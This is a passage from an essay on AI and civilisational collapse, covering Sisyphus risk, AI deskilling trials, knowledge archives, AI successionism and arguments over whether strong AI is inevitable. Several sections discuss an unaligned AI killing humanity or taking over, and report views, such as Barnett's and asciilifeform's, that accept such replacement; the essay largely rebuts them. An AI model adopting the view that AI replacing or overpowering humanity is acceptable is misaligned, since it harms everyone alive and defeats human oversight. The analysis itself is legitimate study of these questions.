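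Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* about how soon machines could do all this alone. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought restarting the plants might take decades because thousands of workers know which settings prevent which faults. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this tacit knowledge because it is profitable, and that a clever enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She considers self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance within 20 years below 10%. For comparison, he cited a sidewalk delivery robot that had worked well six years earlier but still wasn't everywhere.

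If Lee is right, developing the software sooner would do little to protect against collapse, because progress would be limited by robots and factories. Until machines can maintain their own industry, people would also have to keep strong AI running after a disaster.

A model on a disk is even less of a backup. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) keeps a few downloadable models on a USB stick in case civilisation collapses, and compares them to a "weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia". With a laptop and a solar panel, they could be very useful in the first few years. But models small enough for an old phone constantly produce false statements, and the hardware deteriorates. Solid-state drives may start to lose data after a few years without power because their charge leaks away. Hard drives keep data longer, but their moving parts degrade. Capacitors dry out and solder joints crack.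 The largest models also need many specialised chips and matching software.

Anthropic, an AI company, has promised to preserve the weights of its models. *Model weight preservation* describes this mainly as a good precedent. The company's reasons included safety and the models' possible welfare, and had little to do with collapse.

### Facing the danger twice

The philosopher William MacAskill has considered what would follow if civilisation built superintelligence and then suffered a "catastrophic setback", meaning a catastrophe that returns it to the technological level it had at least 100 years before. He puts the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95%, even if 99.9% of people died, leaving 8 million. But survivors who rebuilt would develop advanced AI again and have to align it again. He calls the added danger Sisyphus risk, after the king in Greek myth who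 had to keep pushing a boulder uphill.

Let p be the chance that humanity's first attempt ends in existential catastrophe, and q the chance of a setback afterwards if it doesn't. If the second attempt is as dangerous as the first, the total risk is

p + (1 − p) × q × p

With a 10% risk of AI takeover (p) and a 10% chance of a later setback (q), the total takeover risk is 10.9%, so the possibility of a setback adds about one percentage point. Allowing any number of setbacks changes the formula to p / (1 − (1 − p)q) but raises the total only to 11.0%.

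One percentage point of added risk can still be large compared with the risk from a particular cause. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1% over a century. MacAskill supposed a 5% chance that nuclear war causes a setback after AGI, and a 10% risk on the next attempt. That adds 0.5 percentage points to Ord's figure and makes nuclear war six times as important. MacAskill also suspects that the present world is handling AI unusually well. If the risk is 5% now but would be 20% next time, a 10% chance of a setback adds about two percentage points.

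MacAskill chose these inputs for illustration, but his argument is a serious problem for the premise that strong AI would prevent the loss. He expects the first decades after AGI to be dangerous, with several powers controlling superintelligence and defences unfinished. A pandemic, a nuclear war, or a failed AI takeover that wrecked the power grid could cause a setback then. He also imagines a slower setback, in which frightened people ban advanced AI and low birth rates gradually shut down the remaining industries.

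Humanity would have to get alignment right twice if civilisation collapsed after building strong AI, but only once, after recovering, if it collapsed before. At the middle estimate of a 0.2% yearly chance of collapse, bringing strong AI forward by 50 years would move about a 10% chance of collapse from before strong AI to after it, unless the AI itself made collapse less likely.

The danger of the second attempt would depend partly on what the survivors still knew. MacAskill expects them to lose nearly all knowledge of alignment. Most of the research exists only in digital form, and the survivors' computers would no longer start. Only a small number of researchers know from practice which methods worked, and most of them would probably die in a collapse that killed 90% to 99% of people.

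Matt Putz replied that survivors would work very hard to get this knowledge back. Historians would be fascinated by a more advanced civilisation, and investors could make fortunes by learning in advance which technologies had paid off. By the time anyone was close to building AGI again, they would have good tools for reading old drives. They would also have known from early on that their predecessors had built something like AGI, which might make AGI easier to govern. Putz added that the same discoveries could lead people to invest in AI earlier and speed up its development, for better or worse.

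Putz's argument is strong for anything on paper, but no amount of money will recover data from a drive that lost its charge centuries ago. Another reply gives more reason to lower estimates of Sisyphus risk. Perhaps alignment is either manageable or hopeless, and people don't know which. In that case, one success would show that it is manageable, and the second attempt should be much safer than the first. MacAskill agreed that this was a key point and added that pandemics look more like a matter of chance each time.

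### When people stop learning

Even without a disaster, AI could also weaken what people know, because someone who gets answers from a machine has less reason to work things out. Researchers use "knowledge collapse" for two versions of this fear. In Peterson's version, quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), the range of information available to people narrows over time. Qiu and colleagues looked for this narrowing in records of GPT use. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that they found diversity dropped suddenly after new GPT versions came out and stayed lower, although in some periods it rose instead.

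The other version is an economic model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about one patient, and also learns something general that other doctors can use. An AI that supplies the diagnosis replaces what the doctor would have learned about the patient, but adds nothing to general knowledge. Each doctor benefits from using it, so doctors put in less effort and general knowledge shrinks. Eventually the AI's advice gets worse too, because it depends on that knowledge. In the model, if people cut their effort sharply enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge falls to zero, however much there was at the start.

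The remedy in the model is to share human discoveries more widely or make AI less precise on purpose. The MIT Stone Center's summary describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, adds that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject.

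All this depends on how much people cut back their effort, which nobody has measured well, as *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so no old person teaches a young one. Some real-world signs are worrying. Programmers ask and answer fewer questions on the website Stack Overflow, and people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT handles well. But when someone doesn't post a question, knowledge is lost only if the answer would have been new.

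Strong AI could also do research itself, which would undermine the model's central assumption. Acemoglu and colleagues found that some general knowledge survives if AI generates its own data. That knowledge would survive mainly in machines, though, where people couldn't access it during a power failure.

Experiments show the effects on individual skill more clearly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In two of them, participants solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5 for about ten minutes, and then everyone had to do three more alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews these trials alongside others by Bastani and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, Barcaui, and Contractor and Reyes.

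| Trial | Participants | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani, ordinary chatbot | About 1,000 school pupils in the whole trial | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani, chatbot that gives hints | Same trial | No detectable difference |
| Liu, first experiment | 305 adults | Solved 57% of problems, against 74% |
| Liu, second experiment | 585 adults | Solved 71%, against 77% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software developers | Quiz scores 17% lower |
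| Barcaui | 120 people | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | 0.27 standard deviations higher |

Liu's second experiment is the better guide, because the first may have kept more weak participants in the AI group. The positive result at the bottom is big enough to lift an average student above about 60% of the class, and a smaller gain remained a week later, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026).

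The results seem to depend on what people ask the AI for. In Liu's second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that among Shen and Tamkin's developers, those who handed the work to the AI scored lowest. But people chose how to use the AI, so the less motivated may have asked for more answers. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across a population. The trials are small, and the companies that have data on millions of users don't test what those users can do without AI.

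Evidence about experienced professionals is thinner. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancer. After clinics began using AI routinely, the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the study included only 19 doctors and that the patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection.

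*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after it, not a significant change. The study had only six experienced doctors, so the result is still compatible with a fall to about 23%.

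Lost skill matters to the case for haste mainly because it could raise u, the chance that survivors never recover. A society can do without a skill as long as its machines have it, but a collapse would take away the machines and leave people without the skill. If reliance on AI doubled u from 5% to 10%, AI would have to halve the chance of collapse just to keep the risk from collapse unchanged.

### Cheaper protection

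Several other ways to protect knowledge don't require anyone to solve alignment first. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models how civilisations collapse and recover, recommends "recovery kits" of essential knowledge to speed up rebuilding. Software Heritage had already collected more than 16 billion source-code files by July 2023, and GitHub, a company that hosts code, has stored part of its collection in the Arctic on film designed to last 500 to 1,000 years. Survivors without computers would have little use for either archive and would do better with paper or microfilm, which they could read with simple tools.

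*Create and distribute civilizational restart manuals* includes the even cheaper idea of loading an offline library onto old phones and burying them with solar or hand-cranked chargers. The phones would age like other electronics, so printed manuals are more likely to last. If a manual cost $20, giving one to each of the 80,000 libraries that Rodriguez counted in countries with extremely dry regions would cost $1.6 million plus delivery, compared with more than $10 billion for a single advanced chip plant.

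Survivors would still have to find a manual and understand it. Another worry is that the first group to find one might reach the industrial age within a few decades, while everyone else was still in the Stone Age, and then dominate the next civilisation. Printing many copies would make that less likely.

Alignment research would need its own archive. *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* proposes storing the research and preparing safe havens where researchers could continue it. MacAskill also favours printing the main findings, which would cost very little. Archivists would have to choose carefully, because a library that explained how to build powerful AI but not how to align it could be worse than none.

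Refuges can protect people as well as written records. The residents of a secure, well-stocked site could keep some trades alive by practicing them, but this would cost much more than storing records alone, since they would need food and equipment for years. A small refuge might be enough for a pandemic that ends quickly. If the isolation lasted for generations, a community of a few hundred would be too small, by Henrich's thresholds, to keep even the easier of his two example skills.

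Food resilience works on a larger scale. Storing several years of food for eight billion people would be very expensive. It would be cheaper to prepare ways of making food with little sunlight before a nuclear winter or a volcanic eruption. If this worked, millions of machinists, nurses and chip engineers would survive with tacit knowledge that no archive can preserve. Food resilience would not protect people from an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI.

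## Would it be enough if AI kept the knowledge and humans were gone?

An AI that killed everyone could still keep a copy of nearly everything people had written down, and human knowledge would then outlive humanity. Most people would call this a disaster, but some who want strong AI soon would accept it, and a few would prefer it to a slow human decline.

### Mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec presented a friendly version of the idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He returned to it in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, where he wrote that robots could displace people from existence rather quickly. This alarmed him less than it did many others because he regarded the machines as humanity's offspring. He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He expected a comfortable retirement first, with "tame" superintelligences looking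 after humanity as some grown children look after elderly parents.

Moravec's comparison of machines to children depends on inheritance. Children share their parents' genes and usually grow up in their homes, and very few want their parents dead, but nothing guarantees the same for a machine. A superintelligence that cared for retired humans would be an aligned one, so the retirement Moravec describes might follow if alignment succeeds, but it is little help in predicting what happens if alignment fails.

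In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), asciilifeform was willing to accept a disaster caused by AI, preferring that "bang" to the "whimper" of decline after the end of cheap oil. Asciilifeform considered becoming paperclips an honourable death, far better than old age or a war over the last resources, and thought any intelligence able to take the universe out of human control deserved to have it.

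Another commenter replied that a paperclip-making AI might not be conscious, and that nobody would say a thermostat deserved to control a room's temperature while it roasted the people inside. asciilifeform would still rather risk being cooked than live in a world without furnaces, thermostats or rooms. Someone else compared this attitude to reckless driving, but with everybody's life at risk rather than mostly the driver's own.

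asciilifeform then offered to accept the blame for a paperclip disaster if the advocates of caution would accept the blame for an asteroid that a superintelligence could have stopped. They could safely agree. If natural disasters threaten humanity with extinction less than once in 870,000 years, as Rodriguez assumed, waiting another 50 years carries a risk of less than 1 in 17,000.

*Passing The Torch* (2025) comes closest to valuing knowledge above people. Subjects such as pure mathematics, cosmology, philosophy and archaeology depend on spare wealth, curiosity and supportive institutions, which have rarely lasted long. AGI could store this learning in many places, take it further than human minds can, and pursue it indefinitely, whatever happened to politics or the economy. If preserving and extending such subjects is the highest value, the essay argues, rule by AGI may be preferable to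 the continuation of humanity. The argument depends almost entirely on that premise, and most people who love archaeology love other things more.

Powerful people have expressed similar views. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online material for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recounts a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist for favouring humans over digital life. On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, by the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), collected reactions from people who took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity.

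*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea of AI succeeding humanity spreads because the danger from AI is painful to think about, and seeing replacement as heroic or inevitable eases that pain. This may explain why the belief appeals to people, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want AI to replace humanity from those who want to become posthuman themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers. Others would hand control of the world to an AI and live under its rule. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports such a handover, but people can support one without accepting human extinction.

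### Why an asteroid might be worse

The most careful argument for accepting the risk of replacement starts from an essay that people usually cite in favour of caution, and it doesn't rely on the idea of an honourable death.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ could live at once, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. He also considered using each star to power a computer running simulated minds. At 10⁴² operations a second for each star and 10¹⁷ for each mind, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

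This looks like an overwhelming case for speed, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Suppose that the settled future would last T years and be equally valuable throughout. A delay of d years loses d/T of it, while reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1/100 of it. These are equal when

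d = T/100

If T is a billion years, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should therefore put safety first. Bostrom added that those who count only the interests of people alive today would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive.

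Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the distant future, often use this reasoning to argue for delaying AI. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, replied that it works for asteroids but not for AI. His argument runs as follows:

1. Extinction is astronomically bad, on Bostrom's account, because no intelligent life from Earth would remain to settle the stars.
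2. A large enough asteroid could have that effect. An AI that destroyed humanity would presumably still be running afterwards, and could build a civilisation and spread it.
3. An AI catastrophe would therefore kill eight billion people but leave the larger future open. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement".
4. The 10²³ future lives drop out of the comparison, and what remains is the good and harm that AI could do to people alive today.

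Barnett denies the premise that losing humanity means losing the future. If he is right, a tiny reduction in risk no longer outweighs every possible delay, and someone can favour haste while still caring about the distant future. Haste could still be wrong, because strong AI might be too likely to kill everyone.

Bostrom's larger estimate consists of simulated minds, so he could hardly reply that machines don't count. But he defines existential risk to also include any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. An AI that filled the galaxy with paperclips would do that, so the argument depends on what kind of civilisation the AI would build.

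Let v be the value of that civilisation as a fraction of the value of the human future it replaces. A percentage point of risk is then worth (1 − v) × T/100 years of delay. With T still at a billion years:

| Value of the AI's future compared with ours (v) | Delay worth accepting to cut the risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million years |
| 0.5 | 5 million years |
| 0.99 | 100,000 years |
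| 0.999999 | 10 years |

Rough equality is therefore not enough for Barnett's conclusion. Even if the AI's future were 99% as good as ours, utilitarians would still have to wait 100,000 years for one percentage point of safety. If v is above 1, the same arithmetic favours replacing humanity. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warned of a similar danger, that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a cosmos full of blissful AIs.

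Barnett's deeper objection is that nobody can predict effects over billions of years. To justify delay by its distant effects, someone would have to show that it makes the future lastingly better and doesn't merely postpone a world run by AI, which he considers an extraordinarily strong claim. This objection is serious, but it could also undermine the case for deflecting asteroids. Charlie Guthmann pointed out in a comment on the post that someone who can't say whether an AI's future would be good can't say whether the human one would be either. Guthmann thought the main argument was simply this ignorance plus the short-term benefits of AI, in which case the contrast with asteroids adds little.

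### Would the successors value anything?

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives reasons to think that v would be close to zero. He hoped for a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures and goals that no human could understand, but he thought it would come about only if the machines that shaped the future had inherited human values in detail. Otherwise, he expected the future to be dull.

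Yudkowsky imagined minds that lacked just one of those values. A mind without boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery, but didn't care whether it had discovered anything, would enjoy that feeling endlessly without learning anything. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he admitted that he didn't know whether such a mind was possible.

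These cases show that losing one value could ruin a future, but they do not show that an AI would lose any. Barnett points out that current models seem ethical and thoughtful in the vast majority of conversations. They also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them a better chance of picking up human values than the programs people imagined in 2009. But the successor in Barnett's argument has killed eight billion people. Whatever it learned from human writing, it failed to keep one of the values people hold most firmly, which is a reason to doubt that it kept the others.

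For knowledge, the important value is curiosity. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky argued that people seek novelty for its own sake, while an ideal optimiser, which always picks the action that best serves its goal, would explore only as far as that helped it reach the goal. Critics on LessWrong replied that exploring is very useful, because an AI that has to do science and build spaceships needs to keep trying new things. One predicted that the life of a paperclip-making AI would fill more interesting books than people have ever written. Both sides may be right about different subjects. Such an AI would have a reason to study physics, at least until there was no more useful physics to find, but the history of the Hittites wouldn't help it make paperclips.

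Even a curious AI might feel nothing. Bostrom has called a future without consciousness "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry assumes, without justification, that brains have a special quality that computers can't reproduce. That is a good answer to people who believe no machine could be conscious, but it doesn't help those who think only some machines could be and don't know which kind would take over.

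If there is a 10% chance that the successors feel nothing, and their future is otherwise as good as ours, the average value of v falls to 0.9. A percentage point of safety is then worth a million years of delay. Barnett could reply that the successors might also be happier than people, which would raise v. But v would reach 0.999999 only if these possibilities cancelled out almost exactly, and there is no reason to expect that.

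### Going extinct and being extinct

Much of this dispute is about what comes after humanity. Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process in which the last people die, from being extinct, the state in which no people are left. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that going extinct causes. On further-loss views, being extinct is bad as well, because of the happiness, art or science that will never exist. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than carrying on, though almost none of them would kill anyone to bring it about.

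Suppose a superintelligence persuaded everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, and humanity died out peacefully over 120 years. Torres, who leans towards the equivalence view, would find nothing bad in this. People who hold a further-loss view could still consider it an immense tragedy. If the superintelligence killed everyone instead, both groups would condemn it. A flourishing AI civilisation might make up for the further loss, but it could do nothing for the people who were killed. The successor argument therefore gives someone with an equivalence view no reason to object less to the killing.

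Barnett agrees that replacement would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today. He wants to weigh their deaths against the lives that faster progress could save. This differs from weighing them against the happiness of their successors, a trade many people would reject however large the numbers were. If a burglar murdered a family and a happier one later moved into the house, no court would count the new family's happiness in the burglar's defence.

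Some definitions of "humanity" are so broad that an AI could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction, provided the AI itself counted as humanity. Bostrom has elsewhere defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. In *'Humanity'* (2024), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns connects the definition to what people value about humans. Someone who values reason above all might see a superintelligence as a continuation of humanity, while someone who values particular people and their ways of life would see it as having killed those people.

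### Knowledge with nobody to care about it

People value knowledge as a tool, as an achievement, and in itself. As a tool, it is worth what it helps someone do. A superintelligence would keep chemistry, metallurgy and chip design because it needed them, and would probably soon know them better than any human had. But if it used them only to make paperclips, they would be worth no more as tools than the paperclips. Knowing the right dose of an antibiotic for a small child would no longer be useful, because there would be no children to treat.

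It also matters who achieves something and why. *Unfinished Business* develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's idea that early extinction would be unfortunate, apart from any happiness lost, because humanity would leave important business undone. A complete theory of physics might be part of that business, and an unaligned AI might well finish one, but it is doubtful that humanity would then have finished anything. If climbers die below a summit and a helicopter later lands there to put up a radio mast, nobody has climbed the mountain. A student who completes a dead teacher's proof because both cared about the theorem has a better claim to have finished the teacher's work. Moravec's talk of AIs as our children suggests a similar relationship, but an AI that used the theorem only to pack paperclips more tightly would not have that relationship with us.

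Some people also think that understanding is good in itself, even if it is useless and nobody gets the credit. *Passing The Torch* depends on something like this view. A disk of papers that nobody reads contains no understanding. A superintelligence would understand the papers at least in the sense that it could test, apply and extend their ideas. If this is enough, a great deal of value could outlast humanity. If understanding is good only when somebody experiences it, an AI without consciousness would preserve none of that value, however much it knew. *Value is Fragile* supports the stricter standard, since Yudkowsky thought a universe with "no one to bear witness to it" might as well not exist.

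Even by the generous standard, an unaligned AI would understand only what served its goals. Storing books takes few resources, so it might keep them all in case they ever helped it predict other civilisations. But it would have no reason to study most of them or to keep up the tacit skills of potters, cellists or midwives. To make it the patient scholar described in *Passing The Torch*, its developers would have to give it a lasting interest in mathematics and archaeology for their own sake, which is already much of the alignment problem. If they could do that, they could probably also make it care about living people, and nobody would have to choose between the knowledge and the people.

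## Is strong AI inevitable, and would that be a reason to hasten it?

asciilifeform called AI an inevitable technology, which could mean three things. Strong AI might be certain to arrive eventually. It might be certain to arrive around a particular date, whatever anyone does. Or its effects might also be fixed, so that nobody's choices can make them better or worse.

The argument for haste assumes that people will eventually build strong AI anyway. If so, they must face its launch risk at some point, and hurrying only changes when. Launch risk is the chance that strong AI causes an existential catastrophe if deployed at a given date. But if people might never build strong AI, hurrying creates some of the risk. For example, if the launch risk is 10% and there is a 20% chance that humanity would otherwise never build strong AI, ensuring that it does adds two percentage points of existential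 risk.

If strong AI were certain to arrive on a fixed date, such as 2040, trying to hasten it would be pointless. Advocates of haste therefore have to believe that people can't prevent strong AI but can change when it arrives. In that case, an engineer whose work would bring it a week closer could keep it a week further off by turning the job down.

If the effects of strong AI were fixed whatever we did, the case for haste would be stronger, because safety research done during a delay could not improve them. If our choices do matter, inevitability does not determine the best date, just as a patient who will certainly need an operation may still want the surgeon to wait for clean instruments.

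### The stream and the valley

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that, whatever people choose, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, including AI that replaces human workers entirely. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

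The three founded Mechanize, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described as a company dedicated to automating all work, and their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. They therefore have a commercial reason to persuade talented people that holding back is useless, but their evidence still needs an answer.

Some people who think strong AI is inevitable describe technology as a "tech tree", a term that Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* traces to the 1980 board game Civilization. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Once the earlier inventions exist, the next often follows quickly, from several people at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium with an electric current. Frank Whittle and Hans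 von Ohain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

These cases suggest that few inventors are indispensable, which counts against rwallace's fear that humanity might miss its chance because one young researcher took a job in video games. But nobody was trying to stop Hall, Whittle or Bell, so their success is weak evidence about whether a ban could work. A list of inventions also leaves out those that people could have made but didn't.

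Barnett and his co-founders also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separate for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax collectors and a concept of zero.

Their third argument is about incentives. They accept that people can restrict a technology such as nuclear power, which has good substitutes in coal and gas. But they expect restrictions to fail when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides. Countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to limit them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years. AI could raise productivity in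 almost every kind of work, so they expect any country that abstains to fall far behind rivals that build it.

All of this is evidence that strong AI will eventually arrive. The essay doesn't argue for a fixed date, and it concedes that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Its authors have disagreed widely about the date. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett expected AI to transform the economy in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected it to take at least 30 to 35. By November 2026, in a debate that Patel published, Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

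The essay therefore needs a separate reason to prefer an early date. It gives one in a short closing passage about abundance and medical cures, and these benefits would be a reason for speed whether or not strong AI was inevitable.

### Calvin's engineers

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* compares this outlook to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago also has a product to sell, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI systems that each serve one person.

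Drago began with the Aztecs, who put wheels on toys but never on carts. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals, but Drago pointed out that people could have pushed the carts. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer to track the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the 14th century AD. Someone could answer that carts and clockwork did spread in the end. Drago objects that this answer makes the theory of inevitability impossible to refute, because any missing invention may still be on its way.

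The complaint is fair when applied to the idea that all societies develop the same things in the same order. It is weaker when applied to the claim that strong AI will eventually arrive, since many companies are already trying to build it. But the gap of roughly 1,500 years after the Greek computer is hard to reconcile with any claim that technologies arrive at predictable times.

Drago's best example of steering technology is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power before they could compete with coal, and costs fell as manufacturers produced more, until both could compete. This shows that public money can change which technology becomes cheap first. Drago wants a similar effort for AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. But solar power still had to become cheap, and an AI that needs a human partner may not stay competitive with one that doesn't.

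He also mocked Mechanize for recruiting, on the grounds that people who believe their cause is inevitable shouldn't need to do anything for it. That criticism works only against the claim that the date is fixed. Someone can consistently believe that a railway will reach the coast eventually and hire workers to get it there sooner, but can't then tell those workers that their choices make no difference.

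The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the Mechanize essay treats humanity's lack of coordination as permanent. Groups of people can get better at acting together, and a civilisation that could deliberate and keep to its decisions could choose among technologies much as a person does. Kulveit is right that nothing in physics rules this out, but building such institutions might take centuries, and strong AI may be only years away.

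*Water Above the Ocean* replies more sympathetically, accepting much of technological determinism, the view that technology largely decides what kind of society people live in. Rice farming, for instance, needs shared irrigation, while families can grow wheat on their own. But the essay argues that how we reach an inevitable outcome still matters. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions had to leave their homes. The essay argues that speeding up AI leaves society less time to prepare, so anyone who does it should defend that decision rather than claim they had no choice.

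### How to make something inevitable

Confident forecasts of runaway technology are older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) begins its history with Henry Adams, an American historian who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling. He turned this into a "Law of Acceleration" and extended it to human thought. He predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble a straight line to infinity.

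Later writers based their arguments on computer chips instead of coal. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge gave three reasons to expect machines to surpass humanity: technology keeps accelerating, intelligent machines would improve themselves, and people would do anything to be first. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later worked at Google, addressed the problem that every technology eventually stops improving. He argued that each technology follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then levelling off, but that a new one takes over each time, so overall progress stays exponential.

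His longtime critic Theodore Modis replied that progress as a whole is also an S-curve and that humanity may be near the middle of it. The two curves look almost the same until growth slows, so past data can't easily settle the dispute. Modis's method has failed too. In 2005 he used an S-curve to predict that internet use would level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

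Expert surveys seem more neutral, and Bostrom relied on them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. But Fisher and Severini point out that one of these surveys had a response rate of only 31%, and about 68% of its respondents came from conferences run by its creators. Experts who already took strong AI seriously were probably more likely to answer.

These are good reasons to distrust certainty, though they don't make strong AI unlikely. Doubts about whether strong AI is possible at all carry less weight now, because AI has advanced so much since Fisher and Severini wrote. Their warning about the effects of such forecasts holds up better. People who think strong AI is inevitable have a reason to try to get it first, and their investment makes it more likely. Fisher and Severini conclude that if strong AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed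 it was.

### The physicists' secret

Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison, and some physicists did try to hold them back. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the attempt from letters and interviews. In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and possibly a bomb. Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results privately and publish nothing.

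Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

Szilard nearly succeeded. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publishing, and other American laboratories promised to cooperate. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris doubted that everyone would keep silent and did not want others to publish first. In April 1939 they published an estimate that each split released three or four neutrons. This news led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research began in both countries.

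The argument resumed in 1940 over graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he withheld it after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on uranium before printing them, and within weeks American physicists were censoring their own field without a government order.

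In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured German graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. Germany turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart suggested that publishing Fermi's figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives a less dramatic account. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate neutron absorption of at most 7.8 millibarns. Fermi's secret figure for carbon was 3.0, while Bothe's was 7.5, give or take 1. Bothe's was too high mainly because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity and judged purer carbon practically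 impossible to make.

The Americans made their graphite from exceptionally pure petroleum coke they found in Pennsylvania, while Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Fermi's figure of 3.0 was probably a lucky result of experimental errors, since a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Publishing it might have made Bothe suspect his sample sooner, but it wouldn't have given Germany any pure coke.

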